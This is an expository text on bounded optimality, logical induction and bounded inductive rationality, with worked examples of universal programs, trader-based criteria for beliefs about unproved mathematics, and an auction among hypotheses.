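The slack allows a *universal* program, which is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the time pressure. It uses a construction that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The designer finds the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the universal program runs them in that order. With the three rules above, the first four programs use no rule, rule 1, rule 1 again and rule 3.

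On the original machine, rule 1 first finishes after 2 seconds and rule 3 after 11. If the deadline falls within 10 seconds, as before, the universal program is worth only 0.16, against 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, the rules finish after 0.5 and 2.75 seconds, and the value rises to 0.55. At every moment, the universal program's answer on the fast machine is at least as good as the best program's answer on the original one. A designer who knew the deadlines could build a program for the fast machine worth 0.58, so not knowing them loses very little in this case.

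The factor of 4 comes from the worst case, an interruption just before a run finishes. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the deadline comes just before the last one ends. Almost 15 seconds have passed, nearly four times the 4 seconds of the longest finished run. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3 and has its minimum of 4 when b is 2. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) reports a later proof that no schedule does better. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites the known result that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach 4.

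If each program in the list is only asymptotically optimal and needs a machine up to k times as fast, the universal program needs one 4k times as fast. It also needs a way to determine when to stop, and a signal at the deadline is enough. If every second of delay carries a penalty, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, set at the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach. In the mail sorter, the universal program on a machine four times as fast read letters faster and more accurately than the best sequence for each arrival rate on the original machine. The designer doesn't need to know how much time the machine will have, but does need to know which actions are better, because the proof requires every version of the problem to rank the actions in the same way.

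### Learning the rules

So far the designer has known how good each rule is. In practice, the rules and their qualities both come from data. Russell and Subramanian assume a learning method that finds, for each running time, a rule whose quality is within ε of the best possible rule for that time, with probability 1 − δ. They also assume estimates of quality that are within ε_q of the truth, with probability 1 − δ_q. If the best program has m rules, then the program l that the designer builds from the learned rules satisfies

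V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q, with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q).

The first term is needed because the learned rules may be slightly worse than the best ones. The second term counts the estimation error twice, because the designer may underrate the best sequence and overrate the one chosen instead. With ε = 0.02, ε_q = 0.01, five rules, and both failure probabilities at 0.001, the designer loses at most 0.04 with probability above 99%.

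The actual loss is often smaller than the limit. In the three-rule example with rule 1 at 0.3, suppose the rules are right but each estimate may be off by up to 0.05. The designer can then lose at most 0.02, by choosing rules 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, while the limit is 0.10. The number of training examples needed grows only polynomially as the designer asks for more precision. The guarantee assumes that the machine will meet the same mix of problems in use as in training.

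### Finding the program

In his 2016 update of the theory, Russell still defended bounded optimality, presenting it as closer than perfect rationality to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Hüllermeier and colleagues take their account of his four kinds of rationality from this update. The definition had hardly changed, and the most obvious complaint was still that it describes the best program without helping anyone find it.

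Cognitive scientists have put this complaint most sharply, because researchers who use resource-rational analysis apply the definition to people, as Lieder (2020) does in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, so evolution and learning have to do the designer's work. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, formalized the task that evolution would have to perform and proved that it is intractable. They found the same for two rival theories, in which the mind is a collection of simple heuristics or of specialized modules. All three theories make thinking easy by assuming that evolution has already done the hard part, which leaves the difficulty with evolution. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* tests several ways of avoiding this result for heuristics, including the suggestion that the heuristics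 evolved together with the environment, and finds that they fail.

Russell and Subramanian conceded in 1995 that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to reach with a larger range of programs. They joked that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their eight-megabyte computer. They expected learning to do most of the searching for good programs, and thought researchers would study whether it converges on the best design more than the design itself. They compared this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing its doctoral students. The admissions procedure that makes the best use of the professors' time may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and the interesting questions are whether it exists and how the department might reach it.

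The results of Rich and colleagues are about exact solutions and worst cases, so they don't rule out finding good programs by trial and error. Engineers do something similar when they train a neural network. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that machine learning usually aims for the predictor with the lowest average error among those that a chosen model can represent, even if a better one exists outside that set. The logic is the same, although the limit is on what the model can express rather than on time. Bounded optimality is therefore a workable standard for comparing programs, but it is much less useful as a method for designing them, except where someone has proved that the search is short, as with the lists of rules.

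### Goals and environments from outside

The designer supplies U and p(E), and the program need not contain either. Russell and Subramanian intended this. They begin by judging an agent only by what it does, which allows for programs that act well without explicit reasoning. But the best program can then be only as good as the goals and probabilities used to define it.

Small changes in the designer's values or probabilities can change which program is best. In the mail sorter, the best program leaves out any network whose accuracy is below the value of rejecting a letter. The one-second network, with accuracy 0.59, is good enough to use if the designer values a rejected letter at 0.5, but not at 0.6. For an example with probabilities, suppose rule 1 has quality 0.3. A designer who expects deadlines within 10 seconds will run rule 1 and then rule 2. If the deadlines are actually spread over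 20 seconds, that program earns 0.40, while rule 1 followed by rule 3 would earn 0.49.

The universal program protects against mistakes about time but not against other mistakes. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these can be much worse. They construct a task in which the best program with little computing time does as well as the optimal program on every training problem but arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer problems. By Russell and Subramanian's definition, this program is bounded-optimal for the training problems, so a designer who gave no weight to the longer problems would have no reason to look for a better one.

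A designer can avoid choosing the environments by hand by including every environment that a computer program can simulate, as the theoretical agent AIXI does. AIXI gives an environment with a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. But as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward without considering the agent's own computation. A designer could in principle use AIXI's weights for p(E) and still compare only the programs that M can run. That would remove one arbitrary choice, but it would make the best program even harder to find, and the designer would still have to supply the goal.

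### An agent that learns

In the learning theorem, learning happens before the agent starts work, and the time it takes isn't counted against the agent. The machine in the 1995 examples couldn't learn, because it clears its memory after each episode. Suppose answering a question takes 10 seconds, but a program could spend 60 seconds building a table and then answer each later question in one second. The table would save time overall if there were at least seven questions, but a machine that clears its memory after each answer couldn't reuse it.

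The general definition has no such restriction. It scores the whole history, so the score includes the benefit of building the table once and using it a thousand times, and L_M includes programs that learn. *From Grind to Grasp* follows the same principle for agents with a limited budget of work, comparing complete courses of action, including the computation an agent spends on choosing what to build and keep.

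Russell and Subramanian said that agents that learn were among the most interesting open questions. They expected, but did not prove, that a program too small for its environment would never settle into one best form, and would have to plan for the short term and rewrite itself as it went out of date. An agent's learning can also change which situations it meets next, which violates their learning bound's assumption of a fixed mix of problems. They noted that little was known about such cases.

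The machine may also change. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that people can alter some of the limits on their own thinking, so these limits are part of what they optimize. An AI agent that can rent more computing power is in a similar position. The definition can cover this agent if renting counts as an action and the rented computer as part of the environment, but M then describes only the machine the agent started with.

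### Beyond fixed lists of rules

Russell and Subramanian admitted they had exhibited "only very simple agents". They hoped the asymptotic version would let designers combine good parts into larger systems. Zilberstein and Russell had already shown that if the parts form a simple tree, with the output of one feeding into the next, a designer who knows the total time can divide it among them efficiently. The doubling construction then gives a universal program for the whole system.

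More recent theorems cover a much wider range of programs but answer different questions. Ghugare and colleagues consider every program whose description is shorter than a fixed length, which is similar to fixing the amount of program memory, and ask how much running time matters. They prove that if one group of these programs may run sufficiently longer than another, there is a task on which the best program in the first group does arbitrarily better than any in the second. The proof relies on a classical result in computer science that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in a given number of steps but not in far fewer.

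They also tested a small neural network that applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without getting bigger. On most of their 31 tasks, it did better when it repeated the layer more often, though on the discrete puzzles its performance often peaked at five repetitions. On problems that took more steps to solve than those in training, it also did better than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters.

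Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, compare programs that always run for the same time with programs that can stop early. They construct tasks in which inputs get longer as a number n grows, and most inputs are easy but a few are hard. On these tasks, a single program that stops early on easy inputs gets the best possible score in at most cn + 1 steps on average, for some constant c. Any program of limited length that gets the same score with a fixed running time needs more than n² steps, so the gap widens as n grows. For example, suppose a mail-sorting machine needs one second to read 99 letters in 100 and 50 seconds to read the last. If it stops when it is done, it averages about 1.5 seconds a letter, but if it always allows enough time for the hardest letter, it takes 50.

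Their own network repeats a block of layers until its choice of action stops changing. On a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it solved about twice as many problems as an ordinary network with 16 times as many parameters. When it succeeded, it computed for longer if more pushes remained. Its stopping rule doesn't compare the value of further computing with the time it takes, so it can stop too early for the same reason as a program that looks only one step ahead. Like the task of Ghugare and colleagues, the tasks in their theorem were designed to prove a point about computing time. Neither theorem shows how to find the best program for a real machine.

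## Logical induction and beliefs about unfinished computations

A program that stops computing early has to act on the beliefs it has at that point. Protos could do this because it always had an upper and a lower limit on the probability it was calculating. Savage's gambler has no such limits. He may have to bet on a digit of π before he computes it, while all ten possibilities remain open.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because she didn't see the coin toss that set the input, and she can't work out how the coin landed by thinking. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she could work out by thinking alone but hasn't had time to.

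Probability theory allows uncertainty about events like coin tosses but not about mathematical facts, so Savage's theory didn't let the gambler be unsure of the digit. The restriction comes from the rule that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because every statement implies every mathematical truth. The reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

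### Older answers

Good pointed out in 1950 that consistent probabilities require logical omniscience. He later concluded that a probability may change through thinking alone, and called such probabilities evolving or dynamic. His favorite example was chess, where a player may give White an even chance of winning and, after ten minutes of analysis, a 90% chance, though no piece has moved. Russell and Wefald's game programs used estimates of this kind and revised them with each new computation. Good's idea explains why an estimate may change, but it doesn't determine what the estimate should be before the analysis starts.

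Hacking examined the main argument for the rules of probability, which is that anyone whose betting odds break them can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But suppose a gambler offers odds of one in ten on the digit being a 7, and a bookmaker who has already computed the digit takes the bet. The bookmaker is certain to win because he is better informed, which doesn't show that the gambler's odds were unreasonable. In 1967, Hacking therefore proposed that a person's probabilities need to respect only the logical connections that the person knows about.

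This allows the gambler's probability of one in ten, but also much worse ones. If he knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, his probabilities must add up to 1, and they still would if he gave 0.91 to the digit 9 and 0.01 to each of the others for no reason.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) approached the problem through the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the drift, physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. But in Bayesian reasoning, a fact that is already certain can't change any probabilities. Garber proposed that Einstein had learned a new fact, that the theory implies the drift. Garber kept the reasoner omniscient about simple logic, the rules for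 "and", "or" and "not", but treated "the theory implies the drift" as a separate statement that the reasoner could be unsure of.

Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2. She thinks it has a 60% chance of implying the drift if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, since a true theory must agree with the facts and a false one would do so only by luck. When she sees the derivation, the probability rises to

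(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12/0.20 = 0.6.

Garber showed that a reasoner can consistently be unsure about such implications, but not that the reasoner's probabilities must make the derivation count in the theory's favor. The 60% and 10% still need a justification.

Haim Gaifman formalized consistent probabilities over logical sentences in 1964, and in 2004 he turned to reasoners with limited powers of deduction. In the later work, probabilities cover only a limited set of sentences that the reasoner is considering, and they have to be consistent only as far as the reasoner can check within that set. Someone may be sure that the digits of a number add up to a multiple of 3 and still be unsure whether the number is divisible by 3, until the rule connecting the two is added to the set. Consistency then becomes a matter of degree, but many assignments of probabilities remain consistent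 at each stage.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass began publishing work around 2010 in which an agent decides which program to run. They treat a program's output and running time as unknown facts about the world, like tomorrow's weather. Suppose a contestant has to judge whether a large number is prime, and half the numbers in the contest are prime. A right answer wins €10, a wrong one loses €10, and passing earns €1. Guessing earns nothing on average. A program that always finds the answer has an 80% chance of finishing quickly, which costs €3 in computer time, and a 20% chance of running slowly, which costs €30. The expected cost is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30 = €8.40, so running the program earns €1.60 on average, more than passing. If the chance of a slow run is 30%, the expected cost rises to €11.10 and the contestant should pass.

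Halpern and Pass thus handle unfinished computations with ordinary decision theory. They take the probabilities as given, though, so the contestant still needs some reason to assign 20% rather than 30%.

### Betting against a reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues look for that reason by letting other programs bet against the reasoner each day. The reasoner keeps a table with one row for each sentence of a formal language and one column for each day, and on day n she fills in column n with a probability for each sentence. The table records what she already believes, which can differ from what she could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but with fifteen or sixteen ones they have to stop and count.

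Proved sentences arrive from outside through a *deductive process*, a list that gets longer every day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

Each probability is also the price of a share in a sentence, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 must buy or sell any number of shares in it at 75 cents each.

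*Traders* are programs that read the prices up to the present day and decide how many shares to buy and sell. A trader must write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n, which is what "efficiently computable" means here. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this second condition, traders could exploit any reasoner. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so a trader gains by buying. At 60 cents it is false, so a trader gains by selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would win at every price. If its orders vary continuously, it must do nothing at some price between 40 and 60 cents, and the reasoner can choose that price.

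The simplest way to take money from a reasoner is to exploit inconsistent prices. Suppose she prices a sentence at 0.6 and its negation at 0.3. Exactly one of the two is true, so a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure that together they are worth $1.

| Price of the sentence | Price of its negation | What the trader does | Certain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Buys one share of each for $0.90 | $0.10 |
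| 0.6 | 0.5 | Sells one share of each for $1.10 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Nothing | $0 |

If the prices stay at 0.6 and 0.3, the trader gains 10 cents a day, or $100 after a thousand days, without ever risking anything. The reasoner may close the gap gradually, but not too slowly. If the gap on day n is 1/n² dollars, a trader who buys one pair a day gains about $1.64 in all, however long it continues. If the gap is 1/n dollars, the gains add up without limit. (The trader's orders have to shrink as the gap approaches zero, but they can do so late enough that this makes no difference.)

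Other gains depend on a proof. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that, given what has been proved so far, might be worthless. From day 10, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true. Ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence can be proved on its own.

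Garrabrant and colleagues cover all these cases by valuing a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys simple logic and agrees with the proofs so far. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits her.

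The criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the original ban is implausibly strong, because a bookmaker can exploit a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Hacking restricted the bookmaker to what the gambler knows. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict bookmakers to what an efficient program can find out, and to a fixed amount of risk. MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) develops a separate model of fair bets on unproved mathematical statements, which also includes traders with limited computing resources.

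### Convergence

Most of the theorems have the same method of proof. If the reasoner lacked some good property, a trader could profit from that forever, which the criterion rules out. Convergence is the simplest case. P_n(φ) denotes the price of a sentence φ on day n.

*For every sentence φ, the limit of P_n(φ) as n grows exists.*

Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 0.4 and sell it once the price rose above 0.6, gaining at least 20 cents on each swing and never having more than 40 cents at risk. The gains would have no limit, so the price must converge.

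Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices settle at consistent values. Theorems settle at 1, refutable sentences settle at 0, and no sentence settles at a higher price than one it provably implies. A much simpler reasoner could also meet these conditions by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when it finds a proof.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and their prices settle strictly between 0 and 1. If the Peano axioms are consistent, the claim that they are is one of these sentences. An inductor that uses these axioms will become nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a million symbols, or than any other length a program can compute, but it will never become certain that the axioms are consistent.

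Gaifman asked in 1964 for a reasoner whose confidence in every true universal claim approaches certainty as it checks more and more cases. Later work showed that no computable method can do this and also end up with consistent beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition and kept computability and eventual consistency.

### Learning faster than proof

The more interesting guarantee concerns sentences that the deductive process has not yet reached.

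*Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down, taking a time for φ_n that grows no faster than some power of n. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. If the sentences are refutable instead, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.*

The program has to write the sentences down efficiently, but it doesn't have to prove them. Suppose the proof of φ_n arrives only on day 2ⁿ, so that the twentieth proof takes more than a million days. The theorem guarantees that, from some point on, the inductor gives each φ_n a probability near 1 by day n, however late its proof arrives.

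If the theorem failed, P_n(φ_n) would fall below 0.9 again and again. A trader could buy one share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk. The waits could be very long, but the criterion doesn't limit how long a trader may take.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that takes extremely long to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, so a logical inductor comes to believe each such sentence long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

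When no efficient program can find a pattern in which sentences are true, the inductor's probabilities approach the frequency of true sentences. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method, even one that looks at the inductor's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which the sentences are true more or less often than p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(φ_n) then approaches p. Their example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for the inputs 4 and 4 in full. If nothing predicts the digits of π at the positions given by this function, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Savage's gambler wanted the same probability and would have given the same reason.

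An inductor's record does not always show the frequencies it has learned. For example, sentences could come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each group has its own very remote digit of π. All the sentences in a group are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd, so the right probability for each sentence is 50%. If the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, because only 111 came before them. If the next group, of 10,000, is false, at least 90% of the sentences so far are false. A reasoner who always gave 50% would look badly wrong almost all the time. Because of such cases, the guarantee of calibration is weaker. If the frequency of true sentences among those priced near 80% settles, it settles near 80%. If it never settles, as with these groups, it still returns to near 80% infinitely often.

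### Trust in its own later beliefs

A reasoner who plans to think longer has to expect that thinking will improve her beliefs. This is hard to express in formal logic because, as results from the 1930s showed, a consistent system of proof can't fully prove its own reliability. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it uses probabilities.

Let f(n) be some day later than n, which a program can work out in a reasonable time, and let q be the price that φ_n will have on that day. On day n the inductor doesn't know q, but q is a mathematical fact like any other, so the inductor can have beliefs about it. The theorem on self-trust is:

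E_n[φ_n × I(q > p)] ≥ p × E_n[I(q > p)], with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Here E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ_n counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. I(q > p) is 0 if the later price is at or below p, and rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to slightly above it.

Suppose that today the inductor gives a 50% chance that the later price will be clearly above 0.9. Then, up to the error, it must give a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 that the later price is above 0.9 and the sentence is true. So if it learned today that it was going to be 90% sure, it would already be at least 90% sure. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, lists this trust among the main properties of inductors.

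The gradual rise of I avoids a paradox. A sentence can state that its own later price will be at most p. If the later price exceeds p, the sentence is false, so a high price is no reason to believe it. The left side of the inequality is then 0, so the right side must approach 0 too. The inductor comes to expect that the later price will exceed p by at most a negligible amount.

A related theorem equates today's price with today's expectation of the later price. A trader enforces this as follows. Suppose a sentence costs 40 cents today, and the inductor's expectation of its price on day f(n) is 60 cents. The trader buys one share for 40 cents and sells a bundle of other shares for about 60 cents. The bundle contains a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "the later price is above 0", "above 0.1", "above 0.2" and so on up to 0.9, or a finer division, so that it will be worth the later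 price. On day f(n), the trader sells its share at the later price and uses the money to pay what it owes on the bundle. It keeps the 20 cents whatever the later price is.

### An algorithm that resists every trader

The criterion would be of little interest if nothing satisfied it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that does, for any deductive process.

With one trader and one sentence, the algorithm can raise the price until the trader stops buying, because the trader's orders vary continuously with the price. A trader that still wants to buy at $1 can't gain, because a share never pays more than that, and neither can one that still wants to sell at $0. With many sentences, changing one price may change the trader's orders for others, but a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that suitable prices exist. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which that day's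 orders can't gain more than ½ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gain is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1.

The algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into a single trader. It numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and brings in one more each day. It copies each trader once for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and upwards, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b) and adds up the results. Because of these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

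The algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trader gains at most $1 in total. Now suppose that trader 3 never has more than $5 at risk. Its copy with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/2⁸ = 1/256, so

(gain of trader 3)/256 − 2 ≤ 1, which limits the gain of trader 3 to $768.

Every trader with limited risk has a number and a budget, so the same calculation limits its gains. No trader therefore exploits the prices, which makes the algorithm a logical inductor.

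This protection can be weak. Trader 40 with the same budget has a weight of 1/2⁴⁵, so its limit is about $106 trillion. If it gains 10 cents a day from a pattern that the inductor overlooks, the bound allows the mistake to last about a quadrillion days.

### No date for good beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it an inductor. An inductor may therefore give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0 for the first billion days. A trader who buys one share of the sentence on each of those days makes a billion dollars, but this does not count as exploiting the inductor because the profit is bounded. The criterion puts no restriction on the probability of any particular sentence on any particular day.

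This matters for Savage's gambler, who bets on one digit on one occasion. The theorem on pseudorandom sequences guarantees a probability of about 10% for each possible value only for digits far enough along in a sequence of hard digits, and it does not determine how far is far enough. Hacking's rule allowed the gambler to give the digit 9 a probability of 0.91. The logical induction criterion also allows this on any given day, but not forever.

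There is no general way to estimate how long the inductor takes to reach good beliefs. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence of arithmetic, how many days it takes the price to come within 0.1 of its final value. It could then wait that long and check the price, which would be above 0.5 for every theorem and below 0.5 for every refutable sentence. A classical result in logic is that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way, even if it may classify the remaining sentences arbitrarily. Estimates for narrower classes of sentences are possible in principle, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe the bounds they have as poor.

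The time needed to compute each day's prices is a separate problem. To keep every copy of a trader within its budget, the algorithm checks the copy's holdings against each way of marking the relevant sentences true or false that the proofs still allow. Forty unrelated sentences can be marked in about a trillion ways, and more sentences become relevant every day. The algorithm must also search for suitable prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

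### A standard no bounded reasoner needs

A faster algorithm could not fix everything, because no logical inductor can compute its prices in time polynomial in n, the limit placed on the traders it has to resist. If one could, a trader could compute those prices too. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. The trader would know whether the sentence was true and bet accordingly, so the inductor would have to learn the right answer. But a price near 1 makes the sentence false and a price near 0 makes it true, so the inductor can't learn it.

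The digits of π also show how demanding the criterion is. An inductor must learn to give the nth digit its true value by day n, rather than assign a probability of 10% to "The nth digit of π is a 7". A program can compute the nth digit in a time that grows only modestly with n, so a trader can compute it and bet. This is why Garrabrant and colleagues chose digits at positions given by the Ackermann function. An intelligent reasoner might notice that the digits have no useful pattern, say 10%, and spend her time on something else. She would fail the criterion, although Savage would have thought her choice sensible.

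Computing the thousandth digit by day 1,000 is a modest requirement, and the inductor has to reach that pace only eventually. But the criterion covers traders whose running time is any power of n. Some traders need n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, or 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10, which is far more than any physical computer could carry out. The inductor must still learn every pattern that such a trader can find.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose this class of traders because it is mathematically convenient, and they point out that a narrower one, such as traders that take at most about n² steps, would produce less capable inductors that run faster. Narrowing the class by speed alone would not solve the problem with π, since its digits are fairly quick to compute. Requiring the inductor to resist only traders with short programs, so that it might learn only patterns with a compact description, would not solve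 it either, because a trader that computes digits of π also has a short program. This restriction would need some further idea of what makes a pattern worth learning.

The order in which the algorithm numbers the traders is also a free choice. Each order gives a logical inductor, but a trader near the front of the list influences the prices long before one further back, so two inductors can disagree for a very long time about a conjecture that neither can settle. Defenders can reply that ordinary probability theory has the same freedom in its starting probabilities. MacFie similarly argues that probabilities would be partly subjective in Doron Zeilberger's proposal for "semi-rigorous" mathematics, in which mathematicians would publish a claim with a high probability instead of a full proof.

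Finally, the algorithm doesn't choose what to think about. It goes through its traders in a fixed order, whether or not anyone has a use for the resulting beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a shortcoming and trace the unmet requirement to Savage. An inductor that had run long enough could supply his gambler's one-in-ten probability for a digit that is hard enough to compute, but it would not determine whether the digit is worth computing.

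## Bounded inductive rationality and choice without logical omniscience

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act on them. The simplest way to turn one into an agent is to have it take whichever action has the highest expected utility by its own probabilities. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this fails because the agent may never correct mistaken beliefs about actions it doesn't take. If it is sure that crossing a certain bridge would be a disaster, it never crosses and never finds out whether it was right. Crossing at random now and then would solve the problem, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, wanted a standard of rationality that doesn't require random actions. Their standard requires the agent to test advice before rejecting it, and it counts only the rewards the agent actually receives.

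### Promises and tests

The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In each round it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assume there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given. The agent tries to do well in the current round, ignoring how its choice affects later ones.

The agent also estimates in each round the reward it will get. It chooses using a set of hypotheses, which are programs. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The set can contain whatever the agent is willing to consider, for example every program of up to eight megabytes. In the main results, it contains every program that runs within some time limit, such as a fixed multiple of t² steps in round t.

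In round t, e_t is the agent's estimate, r_t is its reward, and h_t is the reward that hypothesis h promises. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) meets two conditions.

*No overestimation.* The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds eventually stays below any positive number, however small.

*Coverage.* For every hypothesis h, one of two things is true. Either h promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or the agent tests h by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M, and the record of h,

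Σ (r_t − h_t), over the rounds t in M up to T,

goes to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds in which h promises more than the agent's estimate.

So the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects only if tests keep showing that the predictions are too high. A hypothesis that never predicts a higher reward than the agent expects needs no testing.

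Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always taking the worst option and estimating 0, and it can cover every hypothesis by estimating 1 in every round, because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. The two conditions together are much stronger. Suppose the options in round t are a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if the decimal of π at position 2^t is a 7. By round 100 no computer could reach that position, and the bet is worth about 0.1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.5. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

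### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round. The allowances shrink towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit.

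Take the digit bet with just two hypotheses, the honest one and one that recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each gets an allowance of 1/t at the start of round t. The decimals of π at positions 2, 4, 16 and 128 are 4, 5, 2 and 0, so the bet loses every time the agent takes it in the first seven rounds:

| Round | Overpromiser's account | Overpromiser's bid | Honest bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
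| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Bet | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Bet | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Sure payment | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Bet | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Sure payment | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Sure payment | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Bet | 0 |

The honest hypothesis gets back exactly what it pays, so it can always afford its bid. The overpromiser has to save up its allowances before it can win again, and the allowances shrink over time. If the bet kept losing, the next tests would come in rounds 12, 21, 35 and 59, and the round number of each later test would be about 1.65 times the one before.

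An occasional 7 refills the overpromiser's account and lets it win a few more rounds. Each win takes at least 0.5 out of the account and returns 0.1 on average, a net loss of at least 0.4. The overpromiser's allowances total about 7.5 over the first 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over the first million. Since its account can't fall below zero, it wins on average at most 19 of the first 1,000 rounds and 36 of the first million. Each win also loses the agent 0.4 on average compared with the sure payment, so testing the overpromiser reduces the agent's reward by at most about 0.0075 per round over the first 1,000 rounds and 0.000014 per round over the first million.

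The general proof uses the same accounting. Money enters the accounts only as allowances and rewards, so the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards in total by more than the allowances, which become negligible per round. Coverage holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must be short of money, and since it has received unlimited allowances, it must have lost them in tests.

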